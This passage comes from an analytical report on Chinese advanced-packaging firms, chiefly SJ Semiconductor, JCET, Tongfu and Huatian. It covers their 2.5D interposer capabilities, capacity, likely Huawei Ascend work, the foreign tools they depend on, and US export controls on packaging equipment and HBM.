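The organic version, SmartPoser-RDL, matches TSMC's CoWoS-R in line width but has only reached small trial runs. SJ Semiconductor says it suits packages with more than four dies, while its silicon version suits those with more than ten. The organic version therefore seems a poor fit for a ten-die chip such as the 910C.

The bridge version matters more for future accelerators. In SmartPoser-BD, tall copper pillars carry power and signals vertically through the mould around the bridges. Before adding more wiring on top, SJ Semiconductor has to grind silicon, metal and resin down to one flat surface. Ordinary dry grinding can crack the vias inside the bridges, so the company uses a wet polishing method similar to one used in chip factories.

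SJ Semiconductor finished developing a six-reticle version in the first half of 2026. The company says this met the goals of a development stage and gives it a basis for bringing in customers' products. Six reticles is about 5,100 mm², or a square 72 mm on each side. A module that big would leave almost no margin on a 75 mm substrate, so the company also needs larger substrates. Its projects on very large packages are still in testing.

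The half-year report is also somewhat inconsistent about the stage of the bridge technology. The list of platforms gives it as fully validated, but in the list of research projects the first generation is still in testing, and full validation of its structure, electrical behaviour and reliability is among the goals. Perhaps the company has taken test packages through every step but hasn't finished the reliability tests a customer would want. Either way, the bridge version isn't ready for large orders. A third generation for larger packages is in development.

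The bridge version of SJ Semiconductor's 2.5D packaging could enter volume production in 2027 or 2028 if it follows the same course as the silicon version, which went from testing and early products in 2022 to substantial sales in 2023. A customer would also need to have designed a chip for it. The company has budgeted RMB 559 million for bridge projects and RMB 572 million for hybrid bonding, which together make up half of its planned spending on current research projects. It has budgeted RMB 223 million for silicon interposers.

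### Is SJ Semiconductor a generation behind?

SJ Semiconductor claims that it is not a technology generation behind the world's leaders in 2.5D packages with silicon interposers, and the published specifications support this. Its interposers can be up to about three reticles in size, close to the 3.3 that TSMC offers, and both companies produce such packages in volume.

TSMC's largest packages, at 5.5 reticles, now use bridges instead. SJ Semiconductor's six-reticle process is slightly larger on paper, but it has only been validated, whereas TSMC's packages are already a product. If a generation means the largest package a customer can order in quantity, SJ Semiconductor is about one generation behind. The company seems to accept this elsewhere in the same report, where it says it will continue catching up with the most advanced firms.

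Specifications also leave out yield, which would be the most useful comparison. A company that loses one package in 20 has a large advantage over one that loses one in five, even if both make packages of the same size. TSMC has produced CoWoS since 2012, whereas SJ Semiconductor has had substantial sales only since 2023. SJ Semiconductor's yield is therefore probably lower, but the size of the gap is unknown.

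For Huawei, the lag in bridges is probably not a serious problem yet. The Ascends it sells today don't need 5.5 reticles.

### Where do the interposers come from?

Most packaging firms buy their silicon interposers from a foundry. SJ Semiconductor probably makes at least some of its own, although the evidence is indirect.

SJ Semiconductor's listing announcement lists silicon etching, film deposition, polishing and through-silicon vias among its research areas, and all of these are steps in making an interposer. The company also lists joining several mask patterns as one of its own techniques, which it would not need if it bought finished interposers. It has worked for three years with AMEC, a Chinese company whose etching machines include one for the deep holes of through-silicon vias.

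One detail suggests otherwise. Silicon interposers usually have some wires narrower than 1 µm, but SJ Semiconductor mentions wiring that fine only under hybrid bonding, which isn't in mass production. Either its ordinary interposers have coarser wires, or a foundry makes the finest layers, or the company didn't think the detail worth listing for an established product. SMIC would be a natural supplier because of the two companies' history, but there is no record of such an arrangement. The foundry Hua Hong has agreed to reserve production capacity for customers it shares with SJ Semiconductor, but that agreement seems to cover the customers' chips rather than interposers.

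Whether SJ Semiconductor makes its own interposers affects how quickly output can grow. If it does, it can expand by buying more machines. If it buys them from a foundry, output of Ascend packages also depends on that foundry having spare capacity for interposer wafers.

### Capacity and new plants

The company's main expansion project will add capacity for 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging, according to 陈 and 李. The project costs RMB 8.4 billion and also adds bumping for 80,000 wafers a month. A separate project adds 4,000 wafers a month for stacked chips. The 16,000 wafers are in addition to the capacity of existing lines. They cover several kinds of package, including stacked phone chips, so not all of them will carry interposers for accelerators. TSMC's forecast capacity for 2027 is still about ten times as large.

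We have to infer how busy the existing lines are from SJ Semiconductor's accounts. Machines depreciate at the same rate whether they run or stand idle, so profit margins tend to rise as a plant fills up. The company's gross margin rose from 7% in 2022 to 32% in the first half of 2025. 陈 and 李 attribute this to several causes, including fuller use of capacity, a different product mix and price changes. The lines were probably much busier in 2025 than in 2022, but the margin can't show whether they were full.

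In the first half of 2026 the margin fell to 30%, as operating costs grew by 9.8% and revenue by only 7.2%. SJ Semiconductor attributes part of the extra cost to depreciation and staff for new capacity. Revenue from multi-die packaging rose by just 2.6% during a shortage of key materials, so some of the new machines may have been idle.

The company is building two more plants anyway. In May 2026 it started building a RMB 9.8 billion plant in Jiangyin for packages with many layers of fine wiring, and in June a RMB 10 billion plant in Shanghai for stacked chips. Neither is likely to add much output before 2028. Together they cost more than twice the RMB 9.3 billion in cash that the company held at the end of June, which already included most of the RMB 4.8 billion raised in its listing. The company will have to pay for them in stages, borrow or sell more shares.

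Huawei will also have to share this capacity with its rivals. Four other Chinese designers of AI processors, Hygon, Iluvatar, Moore Threads and MetaX, agreed to invest up to RMB 100 million each in the listing, directly or through subsidiaries. 海问律师事务所's *关于盛合晶微半导体有限公司（SJ Semiconductor Corporation）首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之参与战略配售的投资者专项核查的法律意见书* (2026), a legal opinion on these investors, summarises their agreements with SJ Semiconductor. Moore Threads plans to test and then mass-produce medium and large 2.5D packages there. MetaX wants to work with SJ Semiconductor on connecting HBM and removing heat. All four intend to favour SJ Semiconductor over other packaging firms if the terms it offers are equally good.

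### Is the largest customer Huawei?

One customer provides most of the revenue of SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微). The company's listing announcement gives that customer's share of sales but doesn't name it. The table uses these shares and the company's revenue to estimate the minimum the customer spent on multi-die packaging. The estimate assumes that all other customers bought only multi-die packaging, and attributes the remaining multi-die revenue to the largest customer.

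| Period | Total revenue (RMB million) | Largest customer's share | Largest customer's payments (RMB million) | Minimum spent on multi-die packaging (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,633 | 40.56% | 662 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3,038 | 68.91% | 2,094 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4,705 | 73.45% | 3,456 | 830 |
| First half of 2025 | 3,178 | 74.40% | 2,364 | 970 |

In the first half of 2025, the largest customer bought at least 54% of the company's multi-die packaging, and probably much more. If the largest customer was the same from 2022 onward, it also accounted for about 91% of the company's total revenue growth from 2022 to 2024.

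Few Chinese chip companies could spend this much. Moore Threads and MetaX each had revenue of about RMB 1.5 to 1.6 billion in all of 2025, so neither can have paid SJ Semiconductor RMB 2.4 billion in half of that year. Iluvatar is even smaller. Hygon is large enough, with 2025 revenue of RMB 14.4 billion, but at that rate it would have spent a third of its revenue on one supplier. 海问律师事务所 also describes Hygon's work with SJ Semiconductor mainly as a plan.

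Huawei fits much better. Its orders for the 910B and 910C would have grown at the right time, and it also designs phone and server processors that need bumping and testing. SJ Semiconductor's 85% market share is perhaps the best argument. If all of its multi-die revenue in 2024 came from 2.5D packages, all other firms in mainland China together earned only about RMB 370 million from them. If Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, wasn't a major customer, it must have bought its packaging from those other firms or done the work in a plant of its own that CIC didn't count. Such a plant is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

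The company's warnings to investors are consistent with this. 盛合晶微 cautions that geopolitics or trouble elsewhere in the supply chain could reduce orders, particularly from its largest customer. Both warnings would apply to Huawei, which depends on SMIC's logic dies and on scarce HBM, but they would also apply to most other Chinese designers of AI chips.

SJ Semiconductor's largest customer is very likely Huawei or a company that buys on its behalf, but neither SJ Semiconductor nor Huawei has confirmed this. The formal buyer could be another company, since a foundry such as SMIC can order bumping and testing for its own customers, and Huawei has obtained both dies and memory through other companies.

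Even if the customer is Huawei, its payments are a poor measure of Ascend output. In the first half of 2025, at least RMB 580 million of those payments was for services other than multi-die packaging. Some of the rest may have been for packaging server processors such as the Kunpeng, which also combine several dies in one package.

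## What can JCET, Tongfu and the other Chinese packaging firms make?

SJ Semiconductor's larger Chinese rivals are well behind it in 2.5D packaging. JCET, the largest, mass-produces packages that connect several dies through dense wiring, probably on an organic interposer. Its sales from them seem small. Huatian is trying to bring its 2.5D process into volume production. Tongfu has long packaged processors for the US chip designer AMD, though other companies seem to do AMD's 2.5D work. Forehope, a smaller firm, has announced a 2.5D line. None of the four has confirmed that it packages Ascends.

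### Large companies with small 2.5D sales

JCET (长电科技) was the world's third-largest packaging firm in 2024, with estimated revenue of RMB 34.6 billion. Its *2025年半年度报告* (2025) credits the ranking to the research firm ChipInsights. JCET (2026) reported revenue of RMB 38.9 billion for 2025. Liao, in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, expects Tongfu's revenue to reach RMB 32.3 billion in 2026. Huatian's revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB 10.5 billion, more than twice SJ Semiconductor's revenue for all of 2024.

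SJ Semiconductor is smaller than JCET, Tongfu and Huatian in packaging overall, but it had about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D revenue in 2024. That left at most about RMB 370 million for all other firms. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian together earned about RMB 51.5 billion that year from what the industry calls advanced packaging. If both figures are roughly right, 2.5D made up less than 1% of that revenue.

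The total is so large because "advanced packaging" includes many cheap products. The term covers most packages that connect a die through metal bumps instead of fine wires, and most packages built before the wafer is cut into dies. Some of these sell for RMB 0.1 to 0.2 each. A company with a large advanced packaging business can therefore handle bumps and wafers in bulk, but it may not be able to put HBM beside a logic die.

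Profit margins also suggest that 2.5D is a small part of these companies' work. JCET's gross margin was 13.5% in the first half of 2025, compared with 32% at SJ Semiconductor. Huatian's was about 14% a year later. This is weak evidence, since margins also depend on how full the plants are and how much material a company has to buy.

The revenue comparison could understate the larger firms' capabilities. It covers only mainland China, but JCET also has plants in South Korea and Singapore, and Tongfu has one in Penang, Malaysia. A company may also have a working process but few orders. Orders still matter, because a packaging firm improves its yield mainly by making a lot of packages.

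### What is XDFOI?

JCET's main product for AI chips is XDFOI, a family of processes for joining chiplets, small dies designed to work together in one package. JCET (长电科技) describes XDFOI as a very dense form of fan-out packaging and says it has entered mass production.

In fan-out packaging, the wiring extends beyond the edges of the die on layers of copper and polymer. To make one layer, the manufacturer deposits a thin film of titanium and copper, covers it with a light-sensitive coating and exposes the pattern of the wires. It plates copper into the openings in the coating, strips off the coating and etches away the film between the wires. It then insulates the copper with a layer of polymer and repeats the steps for the next layer.

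Wiring like this works as an organic interposer when it runs under several dies and connects them, so XDFOI is probably closest to TSMC's CoWoS-R. The approach suits a packaging firm because it doesn't need through-silicon vias or a foundry to supply silicon interposers.

JCET doesn't give XDFOI's line width or maximum size in its half-year report. A much smaller Chinese competitor matches the 2 µm lines and gaps of TSMC and SJ Semiconductor, so XDFOI's are probably similar.

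Lines 2 µm wide with 2 µm gaps are fine enough for HBM, at least in theory. One layer has room for 250 wires per millimetre. An HBM2E stack has 1,024 data connections and a short side of roughly 8 mm, so it needs about 128 data wires per millimetre, plus wires for power, ground and control. Two or three layers could carry all of these. It is harder to keep a large sheet of polymer and copper flat and to make every layer without a defect.

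JCET says customers use XDFOI in high-performance computing, AI, 5G and car electronics, but it doesn't name the customers or say how many of the packages contain HBM. A fan-out package for a car chip may have two small dies and no HBM. JCET's claim of mass production is credible for the XDFOI family as a whole, but it isn't evidence that JCET has mass-produced a package like the 910C's.

JCET also uses the term "2.5D" for a power module it mass-produces to supply current to a processor's cores. The module may well end up in AI servers, but it's a different kind of product from an interposer carrying logic and memory, so a statement that JCET makes "2.5D" in volume could refer to either.

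### How much does JCET make?

JCET's accounts don't list XDFOI separately. The best available clue is JCET Microelectronics, a subsidiary with a new plant in Jiangyin, which lost RMB 128 million on revenue of RMB 42.7 million in the first half of 2025. JCET said the plant was still introducing products and didn't yet have revenue from mass production.

The plant began volume production of high-end packages later that year, and its 2025 revenue was about RMB 204 million. Second-half revenue was therefore about RMB 161 million, nearly four times that of the first half. But SJ Semiconductor earned RMB 1.78 billion from multi-die packaging in the first half alone, about eleven times the plant's second-half revenue.

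Some XDFOI work probably takes place elsewhere. Another subsidiary in Jiangyin, which specialises in packaging whole wafers, had revenue of RMB 1.01 billion in the first half of 2025 and full order books. It makes many simpler packages, so including all of its revenue would greatly overstate JCET's 2.5D business.

JCET's sales to the computing industry are also a poor measure. They rose by more than 40% in 2025 to about RMB 8.3 billion, but JCET had recently bought 80% of a large Shanghai plant that packages flash memory, and it lists computing as one of that plant's markets.

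JCET's overall profit rose by 79% in the first half of 2026, to RMB 845 million, on revenue of RMB 19.5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *JCET H1 Revenue Up 5% YoY* (2026). Higher sales of expensive packages and smaller losses at the new plants could each explain some of the increase.

### The $1.1 billion expansion

On 24 June 2026, JCET announced a new RMB 7.8 billion plant in Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai. *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage* (Bork, 2026) lists planned lines for dense wiring layers, very fine bumps and large multi-die packages. Making these requires the main skills needed for organic interposers and silicon bridges. JCET expects demand to come mainly from AI, including chips for computing, memory and power supply.

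In *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, Li (2026) sees the plant as a sign that the bottleneck in Chinese AI chips is shifting towards packaging and testing. The investment shows that JCET expects more demand, but it is weak evidence of a shortage today. JCET used a little over 80% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bork. That figure covers the whole company, so the most advanced lines could be full while others have room.

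The first phase will open in the second half of 2028, too late to affect Ascend output in 2026 or 2027. If the plant develops like the one in Jiangyin, its early sales will be small while customers test their products on the new lines. The plant's budget is also smaller than the roughly RMB 10 billion that each of the two plants SJ Semiconductor began building in 2026 will cost. JCET's total investment budget for 2026 is larger, at about RMB 10 billion, but it has to cover many kinds of packaging.

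### Does JCET work on Ascend?

JCET does business with two companies in Huawei's supply chain. A JCET notice from December 2025 lists regular dealings with SMIC's Beijing subsidiary and the memory maker CXMT. JCET had to disclose these dealings because Chinese rules treat the companies as related parties. One JCET director abstained from the votes on both sets of dealings.

These relationships would make it easier for JCET to join the Ascend supply chain, but they don't show that it has. SMIC makes chips for many customers, and CXMT mostly makes ordinary DRAM, which also needs packaging.

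JCET also has a reason to be careful with Huawei. Its plants outside mainland China had revenue of RMB 11.1 billion in the first half of 2025, equal to about 60% of the group's total. JCET warns investors that it could lose equipment, materials and customers if international policy changes. Openly packaging accelerators for Huawei would add to that risk. SJ Semiconductor faces less additional risk because it is already on the US Entity List. JCET's silence about Huawei is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't involved.

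### What does Tongfu do for AMD?

Tongfu has packaged AMD's processors for years at plants in Suzhou and Penang, but it probably doesn't do the part of the work that Huawei most needs. Its experience can look more relevant to Ascend than it probably is, because AMD's MI series competes with Nvidia's accelerators and uses the same combination of logic dies, HBM and interposers.

Liao, drawing on Chinese press reports, writes that the Penang plant makes bumps on wafers and tests them, with good yields, and has passed validation for packaging a product with several 3 nm dies. This work is demanding, and damaging the dies during bumping or testing wastes a lot of money because 3 nm wafers are very expensive. But none of it requires a silicon interposer. AMD has sold many processors whose dies sit directly on an organic substrate.

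TSMC appears to do the interposer work for AMD's accelerators. 华尔街见闻 lists the MI series among the products competing for TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and cites a forecast that AMD's total demand for CoWoS wafers will grow from 130,000 in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027. If so, TSMC would make the interposer and assemble the module on it. Tongfu could still mount the finished module on its substrate, attach the lid and run the final tests. The division of work isn't public, so Tongfu's part in these last steps is also an inference.

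AMD's next server processor, Venice, is a better test of what Tongfu can do. It also needs CoWoS-type packaging, and AMD is looking outside TSMC for much of that work. 华尔街见闻 names ASE (with its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor as the main suppliers, and expects their work on Venice to grow from 50,000 wafers in 2026 to 270,000 in 2027. Tongfu isn't among them, although AMD knows its plants well and badly needs capacity. The most likely reason is that Tongfu can't yet do this work at the required scale and yield. But AMD may also have wanted to avoid depending on a Chinese company for a new and important product, so its choice doesn't prove that Tongfu lacks the ability.

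### Would that experience help with Ascend?

Tongfu's work for AMD is good preparation for one step of 2.5D packaging, joining the finished module to its substrate. In that work, Tongfu has handled large substrates, expensive dies and difficult final tests, and has had to meet a demanding customer's standards.

It would be less useful for building the module itself. Tongfu would have to learn to place HBM stacks on an interposer and keep the assembly flat, and it would need a source of interposers. Liao, who is optimistic about Chinese packaging in general, says 2.5D is not a natural extension of conventional packaging and lists HBM integration, interposer capacity and yield among China's remaining weaknesses.

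Huawei could split its packaging work the way AMD may split its own between TSMC and Tongfu. SJ Semiconductor would build the module, and Tongfu would mount it on a substrate and test it. SJ Semiconductor could then use its scarce cleanroom space for the steps that other firms can't do. There is no public record of such an arrangement, and it would be awkward for Tongfu because an American customer provides much of its most advanced work.

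Tongfu's clearest possible connection with Ascend is through memory, since the lines it is building could stack HBM for CXMT.

### Huatian's 2.5D platform

Huatian, the smallest of the three large firms, seems to be close to volume production. It finished developing a process called 2.5D SiCS in the first half of 2026, according to its half-year report. The company doesn't explain the abbreviation there, but the name suggests a silicon interposer. It also lists large-scale production on its 2.5D platform as a priority, so production at that scale had probably not begun by the middle of the year.

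Most of the customers Huatian says it is pursuing are in memory, cars and large conventional packages. Its revenue grew by 35% in the half-year, which it attributes to a larger volume of packages, particularly for memory and car electronics. It may also hope to use the new platform for AI accelerators, but they don't yet seem to be a large business for it.

Huatian's plans for Nanjing are bigger. Liao describes a second phase of its plant there, costing about RMB 10 billion and meant to speed up mass production of 2.5D packages for processors and AI chips. The latest part of this expansion had hardly started by the end of June 2026, when Huatian had spent about RMB 653,000 on it, or 0.02% of the budget. That implies a budget of roughly RMB 3 billion, which matches the figure in Bork. The planned work includes packaging for HBM and testing controllers for solid-state drives, so only some of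 the new space may go to interposers.

The company can probably afford to continue. It put about RMB 3.4 billion into investments in the half-year, though it also borrowed more. Most of its RMB 813 million profit came from government grants and gains on financial investments. Without such items, the profit was RMB 250 million.

### Forehope and other new plants

Two days after JCET's announcement, Forehope presented a plan to spend RMB 10.3 billion over eight years on a plant in Yuyao, near Ningbo. One of the plant's four lines will make 2.5D packages. The others will make bumps, flip-chip packages (in which the die sits face down on a substrate) and packages with fine wires. Bork lists the intended products as AI processors for devices outside data centres, control chips for cars and high-quality analogue chips.

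Such AI processors are usually much smaller than an Ascend and often don't need HBM. Forehope could later use the same equipment for larger packages, but its choice of markets suggests it isn't building the plant around Huawei. The eight-year schedule is also long enough for Forehope to delay the 2.5D line if demand is weak.

Union Semiconductor, from Hefei, is targeting a market closer to Ascend's. In July 2026 one of its subsidiaries started a project in Shanghai, costing at least RMB 7.5 billion, to make large multi-die packages for AI servers using a process the company calls HITS. The plan covers fine bonding and dense wiring, but gives little indication of whether the company has already made such packages for a customer.

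These projects are part of a wider boom. Bork counts nearly ten large packaging projects in China between May and July 2026, worth about RMB 40 billion in total. Some are for memory or car chips, and most of the money is going into construction for now. If even half of it ends up in usable 2.5D lines, Huawei will have a much wider choice of suppliers by the end of the decade.

### A newcomer with almost no 2.5D revenue

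Xinde Semiconductor (芯德半导体), founded in Nanjing in September 2020, offers an organic interposer called FOCT-R, with lines as narrow as 2 µm. The company says the process became ready for mass production in 2025. But 2.5D and 3D packages brought in only RMB 603,000 of its RMB 827 million revenue in 2024, and nothing in the first half of 2025.

The company has published a yield figure, which is rare in this industry. It built an 11.8 by 11.0 mm package for a customer that designs AI chips for small devices. The package has seven metal layers, six of them very fine. Each layer yielded more than 97%, and the combined yield was above 92.2%, which requires the six fine layers to average about 98.7% each.

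That is a respectable result for a package of about 130 mm², but accelerators need far larger ones. The logic die and four memory stacks of an Ascend 910B probably cover about 1,050 mm². If defects occurred at the same rate per unit of area, only about 52% of interposers that size would be good. This estimate is crude, because a process usually improves as the manufacturer gains experience, and a large package may not need as many fine layers. Even so, success with a small organic interposer is weak evidence that a manufacturer can make a large one. A manufacturer that tests the wiring before placing the dies can discard bad interposers without losing any logic or memory.

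In a research project with Southeast University in Nanjing, Xinde has also designed a sample with one logic chip and four HBM stacks on a glass interposer of about 1,420 mm². The 910B probably has the same arrangement of chips, but it is common in AI chips and isn't evidence of a link to Huawei. In 2025, Xinde was still validating its silicon-interposer version internally but had finished validating its bridge version.

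### Foundries and Huawei's own plants

A foundry could also do some of the packaging. SMIC already makes logic dies for Ascend, and XMC is a foundry in Wuhan. Either could make silicon interposers for a packaging firm or try to assemble whole modules. For SMIC, this would partly reverse its decision to sell its stake in SJ Semiconductor in 2021.

Huawei would gain more control by using a foundry or an affiliated plant, and wouldn't have to compete with other chip designers for space on SJ Semiconductor's lines. But it would have to raise yields slowly from the start, scrapping logic dies and HBM that it can't easily replace. It is not publicly known which of these companies, if any, packages Ascends in volume.

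### Which Ascends could these firms package?

The 950DT would be difficult for any of them to make. It needs HBM beside its compute dies, and Huawei would be unwilling to risk scarce memory on an unproven line. JCET is probably the closest, but Huawei would have to adapt the package to an organic interposer or wait for JCET to offer another kind.

The 950PR could be much easier to package if Epoch AI is right that its memory isn't HBM and doesn't need an interposer. JCET has more than ten years of experience with large flip-chip packages, and its XDFOI technology is designed for connecting chiplets. Tongfu has relevant experience from its work on AMD's processors. Moving even part of the 950PR's packaging to other firms could free a lot of SJ Semiconductor's capacity for the 950DT.

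Huawei used more than one packager for the same dies in the Kunpeng 920. Adding a supplier still takes time, because the new firm has to design its own wiring, build samples and test them under heat and stress. Xinde estimates that a largely new package adds six to twelve months to its usual schedule of one to three weeks. An accelerator would probably take longer.

The table lists the stage each firm had reached by mid-2026, or by 2025 for Xinde.

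| Firm | Platform | Stage of 2.5D packaging | Evidence of Ascend work |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCET | XDFOI, probably an organic interposer | Volume production, but apparently small sales; size and use of HBM unknown | Indirect: deals with a SMIC subsidiary and CXMT, products not given |
| Tongfu | Multi-die packages, mainly for AMD | In development; no figures for volume production | Indirect: planned lines could stack HBM for CXMT |
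| Huatian | 2.5D SiCS, probably a silicon interposer | Process developed, moving towards volume production | None in its half-year report |
| Forehope | Planned 2.5D line in Yuyao | Announced | None in its plan, which targets smaller AI chips and cars |
| Union Semiconductor | HITS | Project started in July 2026 | Aims at AI servers, but no named customer |
| Xinde | FOCT-R, an organic interposer | Ready for volume production, but no revenue in early 2025 | None; its example customer designs chips for small devices |
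| SMIC, XMC and Huawei's affiliates | Not established | Not established | SMIC makes the logic dies; any packaging role is unconfirmed |

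## Which foreign tools and materials does the work need, and what do US rules restrict?

A Chinese 2.5D line still depends on companies in Japan, Europe and the US for many of its machines and some of its materials. China can buy most of them. US rules restrict a few tools, mainly those for through-silicon vias, and Japanese companies can often supply what American companies can't. US rules on HBM are much stricter.

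### The tools, step by step

Epoch AI lists the tools needed for hybrid bonding, their main makers and whether the US controls their export to China. Most of the list also applies to an ordinary 2.5D line, which has to etch and fill vias, thin wafers on temporary supports, cut them up and inspect the results. But a 2.5D line joins its dies with solder, so the table replaces the machines that bond copper directly to copper with ones that place dies on microbumps. It also adds Chinese alternatives.

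| Step | Main foreign makers | Chinese alternative | Is the tool itself controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, which already works with SJ Semiconductor | Lam's yes, Tokyo Electron's no |
| Filling vias | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | ACM Research Shanghai, for copper plating | Yes |
| Thinning and cutting wafers | DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Hwatsing; SJ Semiconductor has Chinese machines in trial production | Few limits on thinning, none on cutting |
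| Temporary bonding | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) | Kingsemi, less established | No |
| Placing and soldering dies | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Smaller makers, less established | Hanmi's machines for HBM3 yes |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara (Japan) | Hwatsing, China's leading maker | No |
| Inspection | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse, less established | No |

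The last column covers restrictions on the tool and leaves out those that depend on the buyer. SJ Semiconductor is on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods, including an inspection machine that JCET can order without one.

**Etching.** The US restricts machines designed to etch vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 µm a minute and with less than 2% non-uniformity. These criteria come from an export-control rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The vias in an interposer are about 100 µm deep and commonly 10 µm wide or narrower, which meets the first criterion.

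At 7 µm a minute, etching such a via takes about 14 minutes. A machine that etched 5 µm a minute would fall outside the definition and take 20 minutes, so a factory would need about 40% more machines for the same output. The extra machines would be expensive, but the slower speed wouldn't stop production. The bureau describes speed and uniformity as important for throughput and yield in high-volume manufacturing, not as requirements for making vias.

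Chinese companies may not have to accept slower machines. The rule exempts suppliers in certain allied countries, which is probably why Epoch AI lists Lam's etchers as controlled and Tokyo Electron's as not. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading via-making equipment from Japan. AMEC's via etcher is a domestic alternative, though there are no public figures comparing its yield with that of foreign machines.

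**Filling.** To fill a via, the factory deposits a thin barrier and a layer of copper, then plates more copper until the hole is full. Epoch AI marks the tools for this as controlled, without distinguishing between countries. That may overstate the difficulty of getting them, because Tokyo Electron is one of the makers and the US exemption for allied suppliers covers deposition tools as well as etchers. Japan could still restrict them under its own rules. Liao names ACM Research Shanghai, which also makes cleaning machines, as a supplier of plating tools.

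**Thinning.** DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu make the main grinding machines. After grinding, many factories use a "reveal etch", which removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the copper vias stick out. The 2024 rule also controls reveal-etch machines that can detect when to stop and correct for uneven grinding.

SJ Semiconductor may not need such an etcher, because it polishes the vias level after grinding, and polishing tools are not controlled. It may still use one for some products, but its method suggests that a Chinese line can complete this step with tools that are fairly easy to buy.

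European companies dominate the market for temporary bonding machines, which glue a wafer to a temporary support, and for the machines that later separate the two. China is stronger in polishing. The Chinese company Hwatsing sells polishing machines and has added thinning, cutting and edge-polishing tools, so its products now cover much of the work on the back of an interposer.

**Placing dies.** A factory can attach dies by thermocompression bonding, in which a machine presses each die down while heating it, instead of melting the solder in an oven. Pressing keeps a thin die flat but takes longer. Memory makers use the same technique to stack HBM. Patel and colleagues say that the US restricts Hanmi's thermocompression machines for HBM3, but that these machines "are not that instrumental" because older ones can do the work more slowly at little extra cost.

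Besi's accounts are only a rough guide to Chinese demand for bonding equipment, because the company sells several kinds of machine and its Chinese customers package many kinds of chip. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI.

Inspection tools find misplaced dies, voids and cracks. A factory can make packages without the best tools, but it will take longer to learn why some packages fail. None of the three main toolmakers is Chinese and two are American, so the Entity List probably causes SJ Semiconductor the most trouble in inspection.

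### How far have Chinese tools replaced foreign ones?

According to SJ Semiconductor's half-year report for 2026, Chinese machines for grinding and cutting multi-die packages are in trial production, and so are Chinese materials for packages with silicon interposers. A broader project, at an earlier stage, aims to identify the foreign technologies the company still depends on and find Chinese replacements.

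SJ Semiconductor has budgeted about RMB 80 million for all this work, or 3.5% of its planned spending on current research projects. The small budget doesn't mean the work is unimportant, because testing another company's machine costs much less than developing a new package. The project list shows that SJ Semiconductor was still qualifying Chinese tools in mid-2026, even for grinding and cutting. It had probably built its existing lines largely with foreign tools.

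Chinese toolmakers are also preparing for hybrid bonding, the next kind of packaging. Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. In October, *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the biggest Chinese equipment companies were entering the field through acquisitions. As far as is known, the Ascend accelerators on sale today don't need these machines, but placing dies more accurately would also help with solder joints.

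Huawei also has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei created it to copy foreign companies' machines, and it has raised $2.8 billion. They also estimate that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its factories and some to take apart and copy. It isn't known how much of this concerns packaging.

### What does the Entity List do?

The US added SJ Semiconductor to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Its suppliers therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell it goods that fall under US export rules. Customers can still legally use its services, but the company warns that some might leave.

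SJ Semiconductor also warns that its suppliers might not be able to keep getting licences (持续取得), which suggests that some have them now. The company is still equipping new lines after more than five years on the Entity List. In the first half of 2026, the amount it owed suppliers rose by RMB 741 million, mainly because it had bought more production equipment. It also put many newly installed machines into service. It doesn't name the equipment makers, but it does business in yen and euros as well as yuan and dollars, which would fit purchases from Japan and Europe.

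In September 2025, an American toolmaker could sell JCET, one of the larger packaging firms, most of the machines in the table without a special licence, although controls on via etching applied to every buyer in China. That month, Patel and colleagues urged the US to extend its controls to packaging firms that work with CXMT, such as JCET and Tongfu, and complained that CXMT itself was still not on the list.

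The US added 140 entities to its Entity List in December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). They included Naura, ACM Research Shanghai and SiCarrier, which make some of the tools China would use to replace foreign ones. The US also restricted certain equipment made in other countries for nine of the new entries and seven older ones.

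The US can restrict foreign equipment under its "foreign direct product" rules, which cover some goods made abroad with American technology or containing parts made with it. Nearly every modern machine contains computer chips, and American tools are common in chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore treats even one chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rules may apply, and the seller must then investigate before shipping. In principle, this lets the US restrict machines from almost anywhere, but exemptions for allied countries remove much of that power.

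The 2024 rule also widened the controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers. Suppliers already needed a licence to send them many American components for building "front-end" equipment, which is used to make chips rather than package them. The bureau removed the "front-end" limit, partly because a buyer could claim to be building packaging tools and then use the parts for something else. As a result, a Chinese toolmaker may have more trouble buying American parts for a packaging machine than a Chinese packaging firm has buying the finished machine from Japan.

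### Which HBM does the US restrict?

The US rule restricts HBM by "memory bandwidth density", which is the memory's bandwidth divided by its area, rather than by generation. It covers HBM above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this. Patel and colleagues say that the US restricted anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) labels the threshold "HBM2".

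The Ascend chips show why the generation names are misleading. Each HBM2 stack in the original 910, from 2019, provides about 300 GB/s and covers 96 mm², or 3.1 GB/s per mm². Each HBM2E stack in the 910C provides 400 GB/s, or about 4.2 GB/s per mm² if it is the same size. Both are well over the limit, so the rule covers HBM2E and even the older HBM2.

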